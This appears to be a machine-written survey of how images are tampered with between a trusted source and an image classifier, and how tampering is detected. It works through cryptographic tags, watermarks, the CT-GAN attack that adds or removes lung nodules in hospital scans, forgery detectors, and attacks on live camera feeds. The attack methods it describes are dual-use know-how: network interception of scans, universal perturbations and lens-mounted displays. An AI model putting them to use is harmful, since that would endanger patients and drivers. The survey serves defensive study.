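# Detecting tampering with images between a trusted source and an image classifier

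## Images in transit and the ways to check them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "cracked casting". Factories use classifiers to find faulty parts, cars use them to recognize what is on the road, and websites use them to tag photographs. If somebody changes the numbers in an image on its way to the classifier, the classifier labels the altered image instead of the original.

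*Tampering* is an unauthorised alteration of an image after it has left its *trusted source*, the device or person that the defender assumes to hold the correct image before any attacker can reach it. The *channel* is everything the image passes through between the trusted source and the classifier, including cables, networks, storage and re-encoding. Defenders can try to make the classifier less likely to mislabel altered images. They can also put a *verifier* in front of it, a program that accepts or rejects each image before the classifier uses it. These aims differ, because the classifier can label a tampered image correctly even though the verifier should reject it.

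### From the scene to the classifier

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in self-driving cars, divides the path of an image into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Light from the scene passes through a lens and a colour filter onto a grid of light-sensitive elements, each of which measures only one colour. A readout circuit turns the measurements into numbers, often row by row, and the sensor sends them down a cable, typically over the CSI-2 interface. At the other end, the camera processor fills in the missing colours at every pixel, corrects the tone, and may crop, shrink or compress the image. In a car, the image then goes almost directly to the classifier. Elsewhere, it may first cross a network and be stored on a disk, and a final piece of code resizes it to the dimensions the classifier takes.

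Suppose the camera processor adds a mark as it finishes the file, such as a signature or a hidden pattern in the pixels. An attacker has these places to work in:

| Place | What an attacker can do there | Could the mark reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Put stickers on a sign, project a pattern, hold a screen up to the lens | No |
| Sensor | Disturb the lens or the readout with sound, flickering light or radio waves | No |
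| Cable from sensor to processor | Corrupt the stream or feed in a different one | No, unless the sensor adds a tag of its own |
| Camera processor | Exploit its processing steps with a pattern made for them | No |
| Network | Intercept the image and pass on an altered copy | Yes |
| Storage | Open the file and edit it | Yes |
| Resizing | Hide a second picture that appears only at the smaller size | Yes, if the attacker hid it after the marking and the verifier checks the full-size file |

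Attacks on the scene happen before capture, so the camera takes an accurate picture of a doctored sign and any mark it adds is valid. Engineers who check identities by face use separate terms for attacks before and after the lens, both defined in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows something to the capture device to interfere with the system, while in an *injection attack*, the attacker supplies a program with untrusted media, such as a forged video of a user. Biometric Update, a trade outlet, reports one specialist's view that injection attacks may be slightly harder to start but scale in a way that presentation attacks do not.

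Tampering is difficult to detect when it happens after the sensor captures the light but before the device signs the image. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that the standard CSI-2 stream from sensor to processor has neither encryption nor authentication, and that vendors openly sell adapters that turn a computer's video output into a valid camera feed. A phone that receives such a feed can give the fake image a valid signature. Kühr and colleagues gave the only attack on this cable in their survey their lowest risk score, because it required several experts, several purpose-built devices and access from less than ten centimetres away. I think the two assessments differ because of who owns the device.

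The forger Jang considers can own the phone and have plenty of time to open it, while someone attacking a car has to gain access to another person's vehicle.

MIPI, the industry body behind CSI-2, has written a security framework in which the sensor itself adds authentication tags to the stream. The tags protect the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip, whereas older methods cover a single link and leave the data unprotected in any bridge chip between two links. This moves the trusted source back to the sensor, but the tags cannot protect the image before the sensor has converted it to digital data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used radio interference to add coloured bands to pictures while the sensor was still handling analogue signals.

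After an image is marked, the threat depends on whether it is in transit or in storage. An attacker on a live link has one chance to alter each image and must act quickly. In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker between the collected data and the classifier, as when a factory sends camera images away for inspection. They note that the usual methods of calculating an attack require querying the classifier repeatedly beforehand, which such an attacker may be unable to do without raising an alarm. An attacker with access to a stored file has time to try many versions and keep the best. Encrypting the link does not protect the stored file, because that encryption ends when the data arrive. A mark that stays with the image can reveal tampering in both cases.

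### How small a change can be

Tampering can be as crude as pasting in another face or too slight to see. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that an attacker calculates to make a classifier give a wrong output. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change that the defender assumes the attacker will make, measured by a stated distance. Given an original image x and a classifier c, the attacker wants an image x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

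An 8-bit pixel takes whole values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the distance between two images is the largest change at any one pixel, a limit of ε = 8 allows four neighbouring pixels with values 120, 64, 200 and 33 to become 128, 56, 208 and 25, which few people would notice. The effect on a classifier depends heavily on whether each pixel is raised or lowered. For example, a toy classifier might score a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 in all) by adding up the pixel values with weights of +0.001 or −0.001. Changing every pixel by 8, with the sign that matches its weight, shifts the score by about 401. With random signs, the score typically shifts by about 1.8. Real classifiers are not plain sums, but an attacker who has a copy of one can compute which direction of change at each pixel pushes it towards an error, then change the image in one step or many small ones. An attacker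 without a copy can train a substitute and compute the changes on that.

A perturbation budget means little unless the distance measure is specified. Under a budget of 8 for the largest change to any pixel, turning a 5 × 5 patch from black to white is more than thirty times over budget, while a faint change of 8 to every pixel of a 224 × 224 image is within it. The patch is the smaller change when distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, because its size is 255 × 5 = 1,275 and that of the faint perturbation is 8 × 224 = 1,792.

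### Two goals

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, set out the choice in 2018: a defender can try to detect the altered image as altered, or try to get the classifier to label it as it would have labelled the original. The second is the goal of a robust classifier:

c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

*Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) calls the set of images x for which this holds the classifier's ε-robust region. With a budget of 8, each pixel has up to 17 possible values, so the grey picture above has up to 17^50,176 neighbours, too many to test every one individually.

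A verifier with a secret key k has a different goal:

V_k(x′) = accept if x′ is x or a permitted change of x, and reject otherwise.

A *permitted change* is an alteration the defender has decided to accept. For example, Sun and Yang's *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* permits JPEG re-compression at quality 50 or above.

A verifier checks whether an image has changed since it left the source, which is separate from whether the classifier labels it correctly. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cracked part with a genuine photograph of a sound one, even a very robust classifier will label the new picture "sound". That label is correct for the new picture, but a verifier should still reject the picture. A strict verifier also rejects an image if someone brightens one pixel by one level, even though the label stays the same.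 Acceptance doesn't make the label correct, since a classifier can get an untouched image wrong.

### Codes, signatures and watermarks

The verifier does not have the original image x. If it did, it could give x to the classifier and ignore the image it received. It therefore needs some evidence that comes with the received image.

A *message authentication code* is a short tag that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. According to IEEE's *Message authentication*, an attacker without the key cannot forge a valid tag for a changed message with any practical amount of computing. The check only passes or fails, however small or large the change. By the definition in NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)*, it detects both accidental and intentional changes, so a failed check does not distinguish a faulty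 cable from a forger. An attacker who cannot forge a tag may still re-send an old image with its old tag, unless the tag also covers something like a frame number.

With a *digital signature*, the signer makes the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This matters when many strangers need to check an image, because anyone who can check a tag with a shared key can also forge one. Signing usually begins by reducing the data to a short digest. According to NIST's *Digital Fingerprint*, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different digest. A signature over the exact file therefore fails after any re-compression, even if the re-compression is harmless.

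Watermarks store the evidence of tampering in the image's pixels. A *fragile watermark* is a hidden mark that is meant to break under any change. The simplest version stores a bit in the last binary digit of each pixel value, so 120 becomes 121 to store a 1. Changing a pixel by one level flips this digit, but changing it by two leaves the digit intact, so a serious scheme has to use a key to tie the hidden digits to the rest of the picture.

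A *semi-fragile watermark* should survive permitted changes and break under tampering. One way to store a bit is to round a value to a multiple of 16, with odd multiples standing for 1 and even ones for 0. To store a 1, the sender changes 120 to 112, which is 7 × 16. If compression then changes it to 117, the nearest multiple is still 112, and the verifier reads a 1. If an attack changes it to 123, the nearest multiple is 128, or 8 × 16, and the verifier reads a 0. The verifier rejects the image when the share of wrong bits, called the *bit error rate*, passes a limit. Because the watermark responds to the size and place of a change and not to its intent, a malicious change that moves each stored value by less than half the rounding step (here, less than 8) leaves it intact.

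A *robust watermark* should survive nearly any change to an image, including attempts to remove the mark. This helps an owner prove where a picture came from, but it makes the watermark poorly suited to detecting tampering, since the mark may still be there after somebody has replaced a face.

### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject an image that nobody tampered with (a *false rejection*) or accept a tampered one (a *missed attack*). Most verifiers have a threshold, and moving it makes one error rarer and the other more common. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for radio interference that illustrates this trade-off. Many sensors have a few permanently covered pixels, which should read close to their dark level whatever the scene. The detector raises an alarm when a covered pixel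 reads above a threshold θ. If N(θ) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below θ, a row without interference sets off the alarm with probability 1 − N(θ), and interference that raises the reading by δ escapes detection with probability N(θ − δ). Raising θ therefore makes false rejections less likely and missed attacks more likely.

If the rows are independent, an attacker who has to alter r rows escapes detection with probability N(θ − δ)^r, which shrinks quickly as r grows. But if one crossing is enough to reject a frame, testing more rows also rejects more clean images. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 rows, a sensor with 1,000 rows would have nearly one in ten of its clean frames rejected.

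Sun and Yang report an "effective" false negative rate, which counts an attacked image as missed only if the verifier accepts it and the classifier's output changes. If the verifier accepts 40 of 1,000 attacked images and 5 of those change the label, the plain false negative rate is 4% and the effective rate is 0.5%. The effective rate is a fair measure when only the label matters, but it is specific to the classifier tested and may differ for another.

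The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens afterwards. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a detector for photographs of screens whose false alarms cluster in pictures with fluorescent or LED lighting, reflective surfaces or a blurred background. It sends doubtful images to a person for review instead of rejecting them. A messaging service can do this, but a car at speed has to fall back on another sensor or slow down.

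### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Papers label the attacker's knowledge inconsistently, so it is safer to describe what the attacker knows than to rely on terms such as "black-box". Sun and Yang describe a black-box attacker who knows neither the classifier nor the defence, a static white-box attacker who knows only the classifier, and an adaptive white-box attacker who knows both. Moon and colleagues call the attacker who knows only the classifier "grey-box". Wang and colleagues allow their black-box attacker to query the classifier.

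The main concern is the *adaptive attacker*, who knows how the defence works, though not its secret key, and designs the attack around it. A defence tested only against attackers who are unaware of it has not been tested rigorously. Something must still stay hidden from the adaptive attacker, though not necessarily a key. In the setting of Moon and colleagues, the defender alters the image slightly before sending it and discards the original, which even their best-informed attacker never sees.

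Five questions bring out what a given defence assumes:

1. Who can touch the image, and at which points between the scene and the classifier?
2. Which changes does the defender permit?
3. What does the attacker not know?
4. What exactly does the defence check: the file, the pixels, a hidden mark, or only the label that comes out?
5. What happens when the verifier rejects an image?

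## CT scans altered inside a hospital network

A CT scanner X-rays the body from many angles and computes a stack of cross-sections, or slices. Each slice has at least 512 × 512 points, so a lung scan with 600 slices has more than 157 million three-dimensional points, or voxels. Radiologists search the stack for small round masses called nodules. Nodules less than 8 millimetres across are mostly harmless, and larger ones are more likely to be cancer. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that adds nodules to a finished scan or removes them. In the paper's tests, the software misled radiologists and a cancer-screening program nearly every time.

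### From the scanner to the radiologist

A technician runs the scanner from a PC, which sends the finished scan over the hospital network to a central server called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The radiologist fetches the scan from this archive and opens it in a viewing program, usually at a workstation in the department but sometimes on a home computer or a phone. These machines all exchange scans using DICOM, the international standard for medical image files and their transmission. Other departments often have access to the archive, as does the assistant who books appointments, whose PC also receives outside e-mail.

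An attacker can alter a scan as it crosses the network, in the archive, or while it is open in the viewing program. Every scan passes through the archive and the cable leading to it, whereas one radiologist's computer handles only some of them. The attacker may be someone allowed in the building, including a patient committing insurance fraud. Mirsky and colleagues list other possible motives, including forcing a political candidate to step down with a false cancer diagnosis, sabotaging a drug trial, and altering a few scans and then demanding money to reveal which ones.

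To find out how exposed the traffic was, the team ran a penetration test, an attempt to break in, with a hospital's full permission. They put a small computer on the link between the scanner's PC and the archive, then scanned a medical dummy. The PC sent one copy of the scan unencrypted to an internal web viewer. It sent another to the archive over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic, but that copy was readable too. Within ten minutes the team had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members from other unencrypted traffic.

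The archive software had over 2,000 installations. The company that supplied it said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Many hospitals have old scanners and databases that cannot handle encryption, and some administrators assume that an archive with no direct internet connection doesn't need it. The test showed that an intruder could reach the scans. The forgeries shown to radiologists came from a separate experiment and were made from a public collection of lung scans.

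### Filling in a small cube

CT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. As the discriminator learns to distinguish fake samples from real ones, the generator learns to make more convincing fakes. In CT-GAN, the generator fills a hole in an image.

The program cuts a small block out of the scan, scales it to 32 × 32 × 32 voxels and blanks the inner 16 × 16 × 16. One of two generators then fills the hole to match the tissue around it, and the program returns the block to the scan with added noise to hide blurring. The first generator was trained on nodules at least 10 millimetres across and fills the hole with a nodule. The second was trained on harmless spots under 3 millimetres and fills it with tissue that looks healthy. The public collection had only 169 nodules of the right size for the first generator, so the team made rotated,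 flipped and shifted copies until they had 11,323 examples.

The surrounding tissue matters because real tumours are usually attached to something, such as the lung wall or an airway. Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder method, using a program to paste ready-cut images of real nodules into healthy scans. One radiologist looked at ten of these fakes and ten genuine scans and identified every fake, but also called three of the genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern. CT-GAN avoids both faults and needs no manual retouching, so malware could run it in the short time between the scan and the diagnosis.

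### What the radiologists saw

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, 70 of them tampered with and 30 authentic. In the first trial they read 80 scans without knowing that any were altered: 30 with added cancer, 30 with cancer removed, 10 healthy and 10 with real cancer. The team then told them about the attack and gave them another 20, five of each kind. The screening program had won a 2017 competition for diagnosing lung cancer, which offered a million dollars in prizes.

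The paper gives two sets of results for how often the tampering succeeded:

| Trial | Tampering | Introduction | Evaluation section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | Cancer added | 99% | 99.2% |
| Not warned | Cancer removed | 94% | 95.8% |
| Warned | Cancer added | 60% | 70% |
| Warned | Cancer removed | 87% | 90% |

The paper does not explain the difference, but the numbers would fit if the evaluation section's figures include the screening program as a fourth reader that was fooled every time. In the warned trial, three radiologists each read five scans with added cancer and were fooled in 9 of the 15 readings, or 60%. Adding the program's five failures gives 14 of 20, or 70%. The other three rows work out the same way.

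The paper's introduction also conflicts with its detailed results, which is harder to explain. According to the introduction, the screening program misdiagnosed 100% of the patients whose scans were tampered with. In the detailed results, the program was wrong about all 30 patients with added cancer but still found cancer in 4 of the 30 whose tumours the team had removed. The unwarned radiologists in those results also missed removed cancers in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90%, not 94%. By either set of figures, the radiologists were wrong about the great majority of tampered scans.

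The trial in which radiologists were warned of tampering is weaker evidence because it had only 15 readings of each kind, so one changed answer moves the result by nearly seven percentage points. The warning seems to have helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, perhaps because an added tumour can be inspected for flaws, while a removal leaves nothing specific to examine. One radiologist spotted a pattern that revealed several fakes. But the radiologists also mistook many genuine findings for forgeries and had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a doctor this unsure might not report a suspicion.

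The team argues that more radiologists would probably not have changed the outcome, since these three agreed closely. But none of the three had more than seven years of experience, so their agreement is weak evidence of how someone with twenty would do. The more experienced the radiologist, though, the more dangerous they judged the fake tumours to be. All three agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

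### Why a more robust classifier does not help

Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN an effective adversarial attack on machine learning. It is one in the broad sense that somebody altered the input and the program was then wrong about the patient. However, as with the swapped photograph of a cracked part, the program correctly labeled the image it received.

In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found the same result with a different diagnostic program. They altered lung scans with three kinds of generator, mostly by enlarging small nodules or shrinking large ones, and compared the program's malignancy scores before and after. The shrunken nodules scored about as low as the benign ones had before the changes, and the enlarged nodules scored about as high as the malignant ones had. A working classifier should respond this way when a nodule changes size.

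Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its label when someone perturbs the image slightly. It assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, but adding a nodule does. At the generator's working resolution, the refilled cube has 4,096 voxels, roughly 0.003% of a large lung scan, but many of those voxels change from air-filled lung to solid tissue, which far exceeds a budget of a few grey levels per voxel. If the defender raised the budget ε enough to cover such a change, a scan of a healthy lung and a scan of the same lung with a real tumour would lie within ε of each other. A classifier robust to changes of that size would have to give both scans the same label, so it would be useless for finding cancer.

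A defender could instead train the classifier on forged scans labelled with the patient's true condition. To label a scan with an added tumour "healthy", the classifier would have to recognise traces left by the generator, which would make it a forgery detector. To label a scan with a removed tumour correctly, it would have to report cancer in tissue that looks clean, although the voxels that showed the cancer are gone. The hospital needs to know whether the scan is the one the scanner made, and DICOM already has ways to check this.

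### Encryption and signatures in DICOM

DICOM has supported TLS since 1999, and its current rules would forbid the readable traffic that the penetration test found. The security part of the standard, *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (NEMA, 2026), contains a profile that requires TLS 1.2 and allows the newer 1.3. Two machines using TLS can agree on a setting that encrypts nothing, which would explain why the hospital's traffic was readable, though Mirsky and colleagues do not name the cause. The profile forbids that setting and requires the machines to drop the connection if an integrity check fails.

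A hospital does not have to use the profile. The standards body writes on its *Security* page that DICOM "merely facilitates" encryption, and that the hospital and the vendor decide whether to use it. The standard also assumes that the machines at each end are secure, according to NEMA's statement of scope. TLS would have stopped the attack from the small computer on the cable, but it would not stop malware in the archive.

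A digital signature could reveal both. The signature profile in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) lets the device that creates a scan sign its pixel data. The signature must also cover the scan's identifiers, the creation time if the file has one, and details of the equipment, so an attacker can't give a signed scan the identifiers of another examination. Signing is optional, and if a hospital accepts unsigned scans, an attacker can strip the signature before altering the picture.

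Permitted changes to how a file writes its values can also break a signature. For instance, a system that passes a scan on may trim padding or write a number differently. Under the rules in NEMA's 2026 edition, a conforming system is to check signatures wherever possible when a scan arrives. Before sending the scan on, it is to remove any signatures that may have become invalid and re-sign what it was able to verify. The radiologist's viewer may then be checking the archive's signature instead of the scanner's, which means trusting the archive. If malware controls an archive that has its own signing key, it could alter a scan and have the archive sign the result.

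Neither tool helps once the viewing program is infected. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that data cannot stay fully encrypted while a program is using them. An infected viewer could verify a genuine scan and then show the radiologist an altered one.

Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect their attack is for the scanner to sign its images, but they had never seen a PACS use such signatures. They also found no medical products that use watermarks, possibly because watermarks add noise that could interfere with a diagnosis. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) reports that many of the available protections are not in common use. An expert interviewed for Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* blames manufacturers for not building most of the security features into their products.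 He wants every receiving system to check the creator's signature and give a warning if it is missing.

Clunie (2024), who edits the DICOM standard, takes a different view. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, his slides for a meeting on lung screening, he describes integrity checks such as hashes and signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive", and says reliable transport and storage are usually deemed sufficient in practice. That position is fair for accidental corruption but much less convincing for deliberate tampering, because reliable storage also preserves a forged scan. These are all impressions from well-placed people, not counts of how many hospitals sign their scans.

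In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves used scan data from November and December 2025 to identify 3,627 DICOM servers, in more than 100 countries, that anyone can reach from the internet. Only five, or 0.14%, were on the port reserved for DICOM over TLS, though some others may run TLS on a different port. Huq and Alves work for a company that sells security products. Their total is close to that of a 2023 survey, which found 3,806 systems exposing over 59 million patient records, according to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026).

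*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) warns that totals like these can be too high, because internet scans also pick up decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Huq and Alves tried to filter out the decoys. However, their figures cover only exposed servers, and an outside scan cannot detect traffic inside a hospital, such as the traffic in the penetration test.

### Detectors trained on tampered scans

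When scans carry no signature, a hospital can only look for traces of forgery in the scan itself. Tools made for ordinary photographs do this badly. Many look for signs of compression or of a camera's internal processing, but hospitals do not usually compress CT scans, and a scanner computes its slices from X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues tried one method based on camera noise, and it did not work on their forgeries without adaptation. CT scans also have a single channel with about 4,096 grey levels, while an ordinary grey picture has 256. According to *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*, this is why a model trained on ordinary pictures helps little.

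Zingarini and colleagues used their collection of 8,577 tampered scans to test a detector trained on ordinary images. It was right about half the time, no better than chance, even when they gave it the location to check. After they retrained it on CT scans from one of three generators, its accuracy was above 90% on scans from the other two.

The detectors varied more when they were not given a location to check. The team set each one to raise a false alarm on 1% of authentic scans and tested it on forgeries from a generator it had not been trained on. TruFor did best, catching between 89% and nearly 100% of the forgeries. Xception, a network often used to find fake faces, caught 38% in its worst case.

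*HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports lower figures for the same kind of test. It measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered scan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen authentic one, so guessing gives 50%. Its detector divides each slice into small patches, learns which patches and slices to weight most, and scores the scan by its most suspicious stretch. When trained on one generator and tested on others, it averaged 92.0%. The other detectors tested averaged between 62% and 83%, with TruFor at 80.3%.

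The two papers report results for TruFor that are hard to reconcile. Zingarini and colleagues trained it on scans from one generator, Pix2Pix, and tested it on scans from another, CycleGAN. It caught 95.9% of forgeries at a 1% false alarm rate. That implies an AUC of at least 95%, but Pontorno and colleagues report 84.0% for the same pair of generators. Differences in how the two teams retrained TruFor may explain the gap. Researchers presenting a new detector also have less reason to get the best performance from its rivals, so the new detector's nine-point lead over the strongest of them deserves some caution.

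It is also unclear how new the "unseen" generators were. Pontorno and colleagues treat Pix2Pix and CT-GAN as different generators, but Zingarini and colleagues explain that their Pix2Pix generator is the CT-GAN network, retrained. Nevertheless, the new detector scored only 88.4% when trained on Pix2Pix scans and tested on CT-GAN scans, compared with 99.3% when tested on scans from a diffusion model, which works on a different principle. Something besides the type of generator must affect the result, perhaps the way each team processed its scans. All the scans came from one collection of chest CTs, and Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested data from other hospitals, other scanner settings or other parts of the body.

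Other recent papers report success on a wider range of images. *MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on four datasets from generators its detector had not seen. Two of those datasets contained only fakes, so *MedForge* added real chest X-rays from another collection, and a detector can score well on such a mixture partly by telling the collections apart. *CTForensics* (2026) claims strong generalisation across ten generators and 75,990 images. The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts on several types of scan. These last two papers cover AI-generated medical images in general, and a detector that recognises a wholly synthetic slice may still miss a 16-millimetre edit in a genuine one.

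Detectors can work on generators they were not trained on, at least within one collection of chest scans. Using one in a hospital is harder, because nearly every scan it checks will be authentic. The United States performed about 79 million CT scans in 2016. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector would flag about 790,000 authentic scans a year. If one scan in 100,000 were tampered with, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every forgery caught. For each false alarm, somebody would have to find another copy of the scan or give the patient a second dose of X-rays.

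These tests also used forgeries made without regard to the detector. Zingarini and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool detectors, leaving them for later research. The generator in a generative adversarial network is trained to fool a discriminator, so an attacker with a copy of the hospital's detector could train the generator to fool that too.

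## Perturbations added to a live camera feed

An attacker altering a live camera feed has less time than someone editing a stored CT scan, because each image must be finished before the next frame. At 30 frames a second, that leaves about 33 milliseconds per image. The attacker also usually can't see the classifier's output.

The usual methods of calculating an adversarial perturbation are too slow for a live camera feed. Wang and colleagues timed two of them on very small images. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which refines the perturbation over many steps, took 58 to 78 seconds per image. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, took nearly two seconds. Two published attacks avoid this delay by doing the slow calculations beforehand.

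### A decoder trained in advance

The attack by Wang and colleagues uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They trained the decoder to produce images that look much like the originals but that the classifier mislabels. After training, altering each live image takes only one pass through the networks.

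The tests used MNIST, which has handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of ten kinds of object at 32 × 32. The method took 0.2 milliseconds per image on MNIST and 0.35 on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline figure of 10,000 times faster comes from the comparison with the fast gradient sign method, and the ratios are about 9,400 on MNIST and 5,600 on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method took about two seconds per image, which is surprisingly long for one step on such a small picture, so much of that gap may be software overhead. The advantage over the Carlini and Wagner attack is larger and more believable, at 165,000 times or more.

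The attacker can insert an autoencoder in front of the classifier. Some systems already have one, for example to compress data from a network of sensors, so the attacker only has to replace the decoder. Wang and colleagues therefore define four settings, in which the attacker has access to the inner workings of the encoder, the classifier, both or neither. In each setting they trained ten decoders, each designed to produce a different wrong label. The table gives the average success rate, with the rates for the worst and best labels in brackets.

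| Setting | What the attacker has | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-white-box | Encoder and classifier | 97.6% (96.1–99.2) | 99.6% (99.0–100) |
| Black-box-encoder | Classifier only | 97.9% (95.7–99.3) | 99.7% (98.7–100) |
| Black-box-classifier | Encoder only | 38.2% (17.8–61.5) | 58.6% (31.1–90.0) |
| Double-black-box | Neither | 37.6% (15.7–56.4) | 58.1% (24.8–90.0) |

The attacker therefore needs a copy of the classifier to reach the reported success rate of over 95%. Without one, the attacker has to train a substitute and hope that images that fool it also fool the target classifier, which worked about 40% of the time on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who accepts any wrong label generally succeeds more often.

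Having the encoder made almost no difference, although the paper is inconsistent about what "neither" means. Under its definition, the attacker may not query the encoder to learn about it. In the method it describes, the attacker does query it, which the paper justifies by saying that the attacker is an insider.

The changes to the images are also clearly visible. On CIFAR-10, the average change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was about 30 times that of the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the images were blurry. Wang and colleagues blame the autoencoder and suggest a better one would help. The visible changes may not matter if nobody is watching the feed, but these tests are weak evidence about images from a car camera with millions of pixels.

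### One pattern for every frame

A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern δ that fools a classifier on most images instead of one:

c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) for most x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker computes δ once from sample images. After that, altering a frame takes one addition per pixel, which a cheap computer can do without analyzing the frame. Another team built this attack for a USB camera. They put a small Linux computer between the camera and the machine running the recognition software. The small computer imitated the camera and added δ to the video.

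Their target was YOLO, which is an object detector, not a classifier. A classifier gives the whole image one label, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a type of object and a confidence score. It can therefore fail by reporting objects that are not there or by missing objects that are. The standard accuracy score for detectors falls to about zero in both cases, so the team devised three measures of its own. It computed the pattern on one map of a driving simulator and tested it on that map and six others, with a budget of 8:

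| Measure | Map used to compute the pattern | Six other maps |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in raw confidence score | 7.10 | 3.82 to 6.18 |
| Average number of boxes reported | 346 | 25 to 100 |
| Boxes that stayed the same | 0.08% | 0.3% to 11.2% |

Raw confidence is on a logarithmic scale, so even the smallest rise, 3.82, multiplies the odds the detector gives to an object by about 46. An earlier attack called TOG, with the same budget, left between 65% and 97% of boxes unchanged on the six other maps. The comparison somewhat favors the new attack, because the team gradually reduced the step size when calculating its own attack but not when calculating TOG.

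The attacker never has to log in to the car's computer, but does need a copy of the detector, because the pattern is computed from the detector's internal calculations. The team's claim that the attack assumes no access to the detection system is therefore true only of the car's computer. The results also measure disruption more than control. A car that suddenly detects 100 objects would probably brake or shut the system down, which is dangerous but gives the attacker much less control than making the car read a stop sign as a speed limit.

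The same researchers could compute a fresh perturbation for 12.4 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, faster than the 10 frames a second in their driving videos. Consecutive frames are so alike that an interceptor can also start from the previous frame's perturbation and improve it by one step. An interceptor with a copy of the model and a good graphics card can therefore tailor the attack to each frame within the time limit.

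### Changing the light instead of the data

An attacker without access to the cable may still be able to tamper with the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a mostly translucent sticker placed over the lens that acts like a universal perturbation applied optically. It made classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, return the attacker's chosen label 49.6% of the time.

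A sticker cannot change once it is in place, so *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a transparent display slightly larger than an Apple Watch. The system, EvilEye, uses a second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of road signs, to identify what is coming into view, then displays a pattern prepared for that kind of sign. Because the display sits close to the lens, EvilEye works far better in daylight than attacks that project a pattern onto the sign. Earlier tests had shown that those attacks work only up to about 120 lux, the level of a dim room.

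The team tested EvilEye on miniature signs 3 centimetres wide, at distances equivalent to up to 12 metres for a full-size sign. It fooled a sign classifier in every frame at up to 600 lux and in 88.7% of frames at 3,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast noon. Object detectors were harder to fool as the light grew stronger. As with the decoder attack, knowing the target model mattered. Patterns made for either of two detectors often fooled the other detector but almost never fooled the classifier.

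As with a doctored sign, any mark the camera adds to these pictures will be valid, so the defender has to look for the device itself. Han and colleagues note that self-driving vehicles often have obstruction detectors and turn off automated steering when something covers a camera, so they designed their patterns to resemble ordinary lens distortion.

Radio interference reaches the image a little later, inside the camera. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used it to control the brightness of individual pixels in CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and industrial cameras, and showed that it could disrupt automatic barcode scanning. In the CMOS sensors that most other cameras use, the interference usually has a much cruder effect, which Zhang and colleagues describe as purple stripes. Stripes can still hide a motorbike from a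 car's detector, according to *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025).

### A code for every frame

The sensor can add a message authentication code to each frame so that the processor can detect changes made on the cable. Frames altered by the decoder attack or the universal perturbation fail this check, however well the attacker knows the classifier.

The security framework from MIPI works this way for cameras that use the CSI-2 interface. Before any video flows, the two ends identify themselves with certificates or a key installed in advance, and agree on keys for the session. A computer posing as the camera, as in the USB attack, would fail at this stage. (The framework does not cover USB cameras.)

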